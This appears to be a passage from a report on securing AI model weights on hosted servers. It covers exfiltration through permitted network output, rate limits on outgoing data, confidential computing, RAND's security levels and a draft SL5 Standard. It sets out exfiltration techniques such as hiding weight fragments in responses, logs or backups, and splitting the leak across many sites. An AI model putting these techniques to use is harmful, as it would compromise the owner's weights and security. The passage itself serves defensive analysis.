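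Habryka's case also has gaps. Nobody has published a demonstration of weights taken from a working Nitro or Google server, and he doesn't know what protections Anthropic has arranged privately. The weights are in the accelerators' memory most of the time. That memory usually sits inside the chip package, where an interposer made for ordinary memory modules wouldn't fit, so a thief might have to intercept the weights, or their key, as the server loads them. The theft would also require several people to keep a secret whose exposure could ruin the company's cloud business. On the public evidence, a well-equipped team with the owner's backing could probably succeed, and the main obstacles are the risk of discovery and the lack of a strong motive.

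### Theft through permitted connections

A thief usually has to copy the weights out over a network. A server that answers customers must be able to send data out, and boot measurements don't record what it sends. An intruder could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary responses, or in the logs and backups that the server regularly sends to other machines.

One defence is to limit how fast data can leave. If the weights are much larger than the server's legitimate output, a low enough limit makes theft very slow:

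`time to copy the weights = size of the weights / outgoing data rate`

For one terabyte, the results are:

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy the weights |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days |
| 256 kilobits per second | About a year |

The lowest limit still allows roughly 8,000 tokens of text per second, if a token (the unit in which a language model writes) takes up about four bytes. That might be enough for a research team but not for a popular public service. An intruder who controls 100 sites holding the same weights can also leak a hundredth of the file from each, which cuts the time from a year to less than four days. Storing each parameter in one byte instead of two would halve that time.

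Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds even if an intruder takes over the software. They suggest saving capacity by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from outgoing answers. Some of RAND's experts considered limits of this kind extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

### What encrypted memory adds

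Confidential virtual machines would weaken several of the attacks above, because an intruder who escapes into the host, or reaches host memory through the BMC, should find only encrypted data. RAND reports that its experts overwhelmingly agreed confidential computing was the next strategic step for protecting weights, although it wasn't ready for production in mid-2024.

A server that booted correctly can still leak weights if the program that decrypts them has a flaw, since that program has to handle them unencrypted, or if its developers are dishonest. Thiergart and colleagues note that memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs relies on a protected environment in the main processor, so a failure there could expose the GPU as well. They add that the threat models for commercial products exclude physical attacks.

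### RAND's levels and the SL5 Standard

RAND's 2024 study sets out five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop. The measures most relevant to hosted weights are:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Relevant measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Devices with a root of trust, such as a TPM |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Keys kept in a key management system |
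| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Restricted interfaces to the weights, and frequent comparison with a known good configuration |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | Confidential computing, hardware limits on output, and four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on a completely isolated network, formal verification of key hardware, and eight independent layers |

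RAND's overview of the security levels mentions a root of trust only at SL1, as part of any reasonably modern device. This suggests that RAND treats it as a foundation for the other measures, which provide most of the protection against stronger attackers. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve and said that serving models to customers at that level would require more research.

The *SL5 Standard*, a first draft from March 2026, comes from a non-profit task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. The draft assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It is much more specific than RAND about accelerators. Each one that handles protected weights needs:

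- an integrated root of trust, with an identity set in hardware and key storage that the host can't reach
- signed boot measurements that a remote party can verify without trusting the host
- a check that accepts only firmware signed by the manufacturer, and a signature check on every program it runs
- control over its own memory, so that even a privileged host can't read it
- encryption on its links to other accelerators
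- tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted, including the computing cores and memory

The accelerators must also authenticate one another before they exchange data, and the operator must keep verifying their attestation after boot. The firmware rule requires only the manufacturer's signature, but Caliptra can also require the owner's.

Most of the draft concerns what surrounds the accelerator. Under its rules, the weights stay in enclaves, each within a single building and on a network with no outside connection. Only tested and signed code runs there, and nobody may write programs interactively. Rooms are shielded against stray radio signals, and two vetted people must be present at all times. Larger transfers between enclaves travel on encrypted drives. These rules suit a company that uses a model for its own research. A public service hosted in a rented cloud couldn't follow them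 as written, because its customers connect from outside.

Buyers also can't yet get a chip that does everything the draft calls for. Thiergart and colleagues conclude that current commercial accelerators fall short and warn that new hardware security features take years to develop. They say it is an open question whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time.
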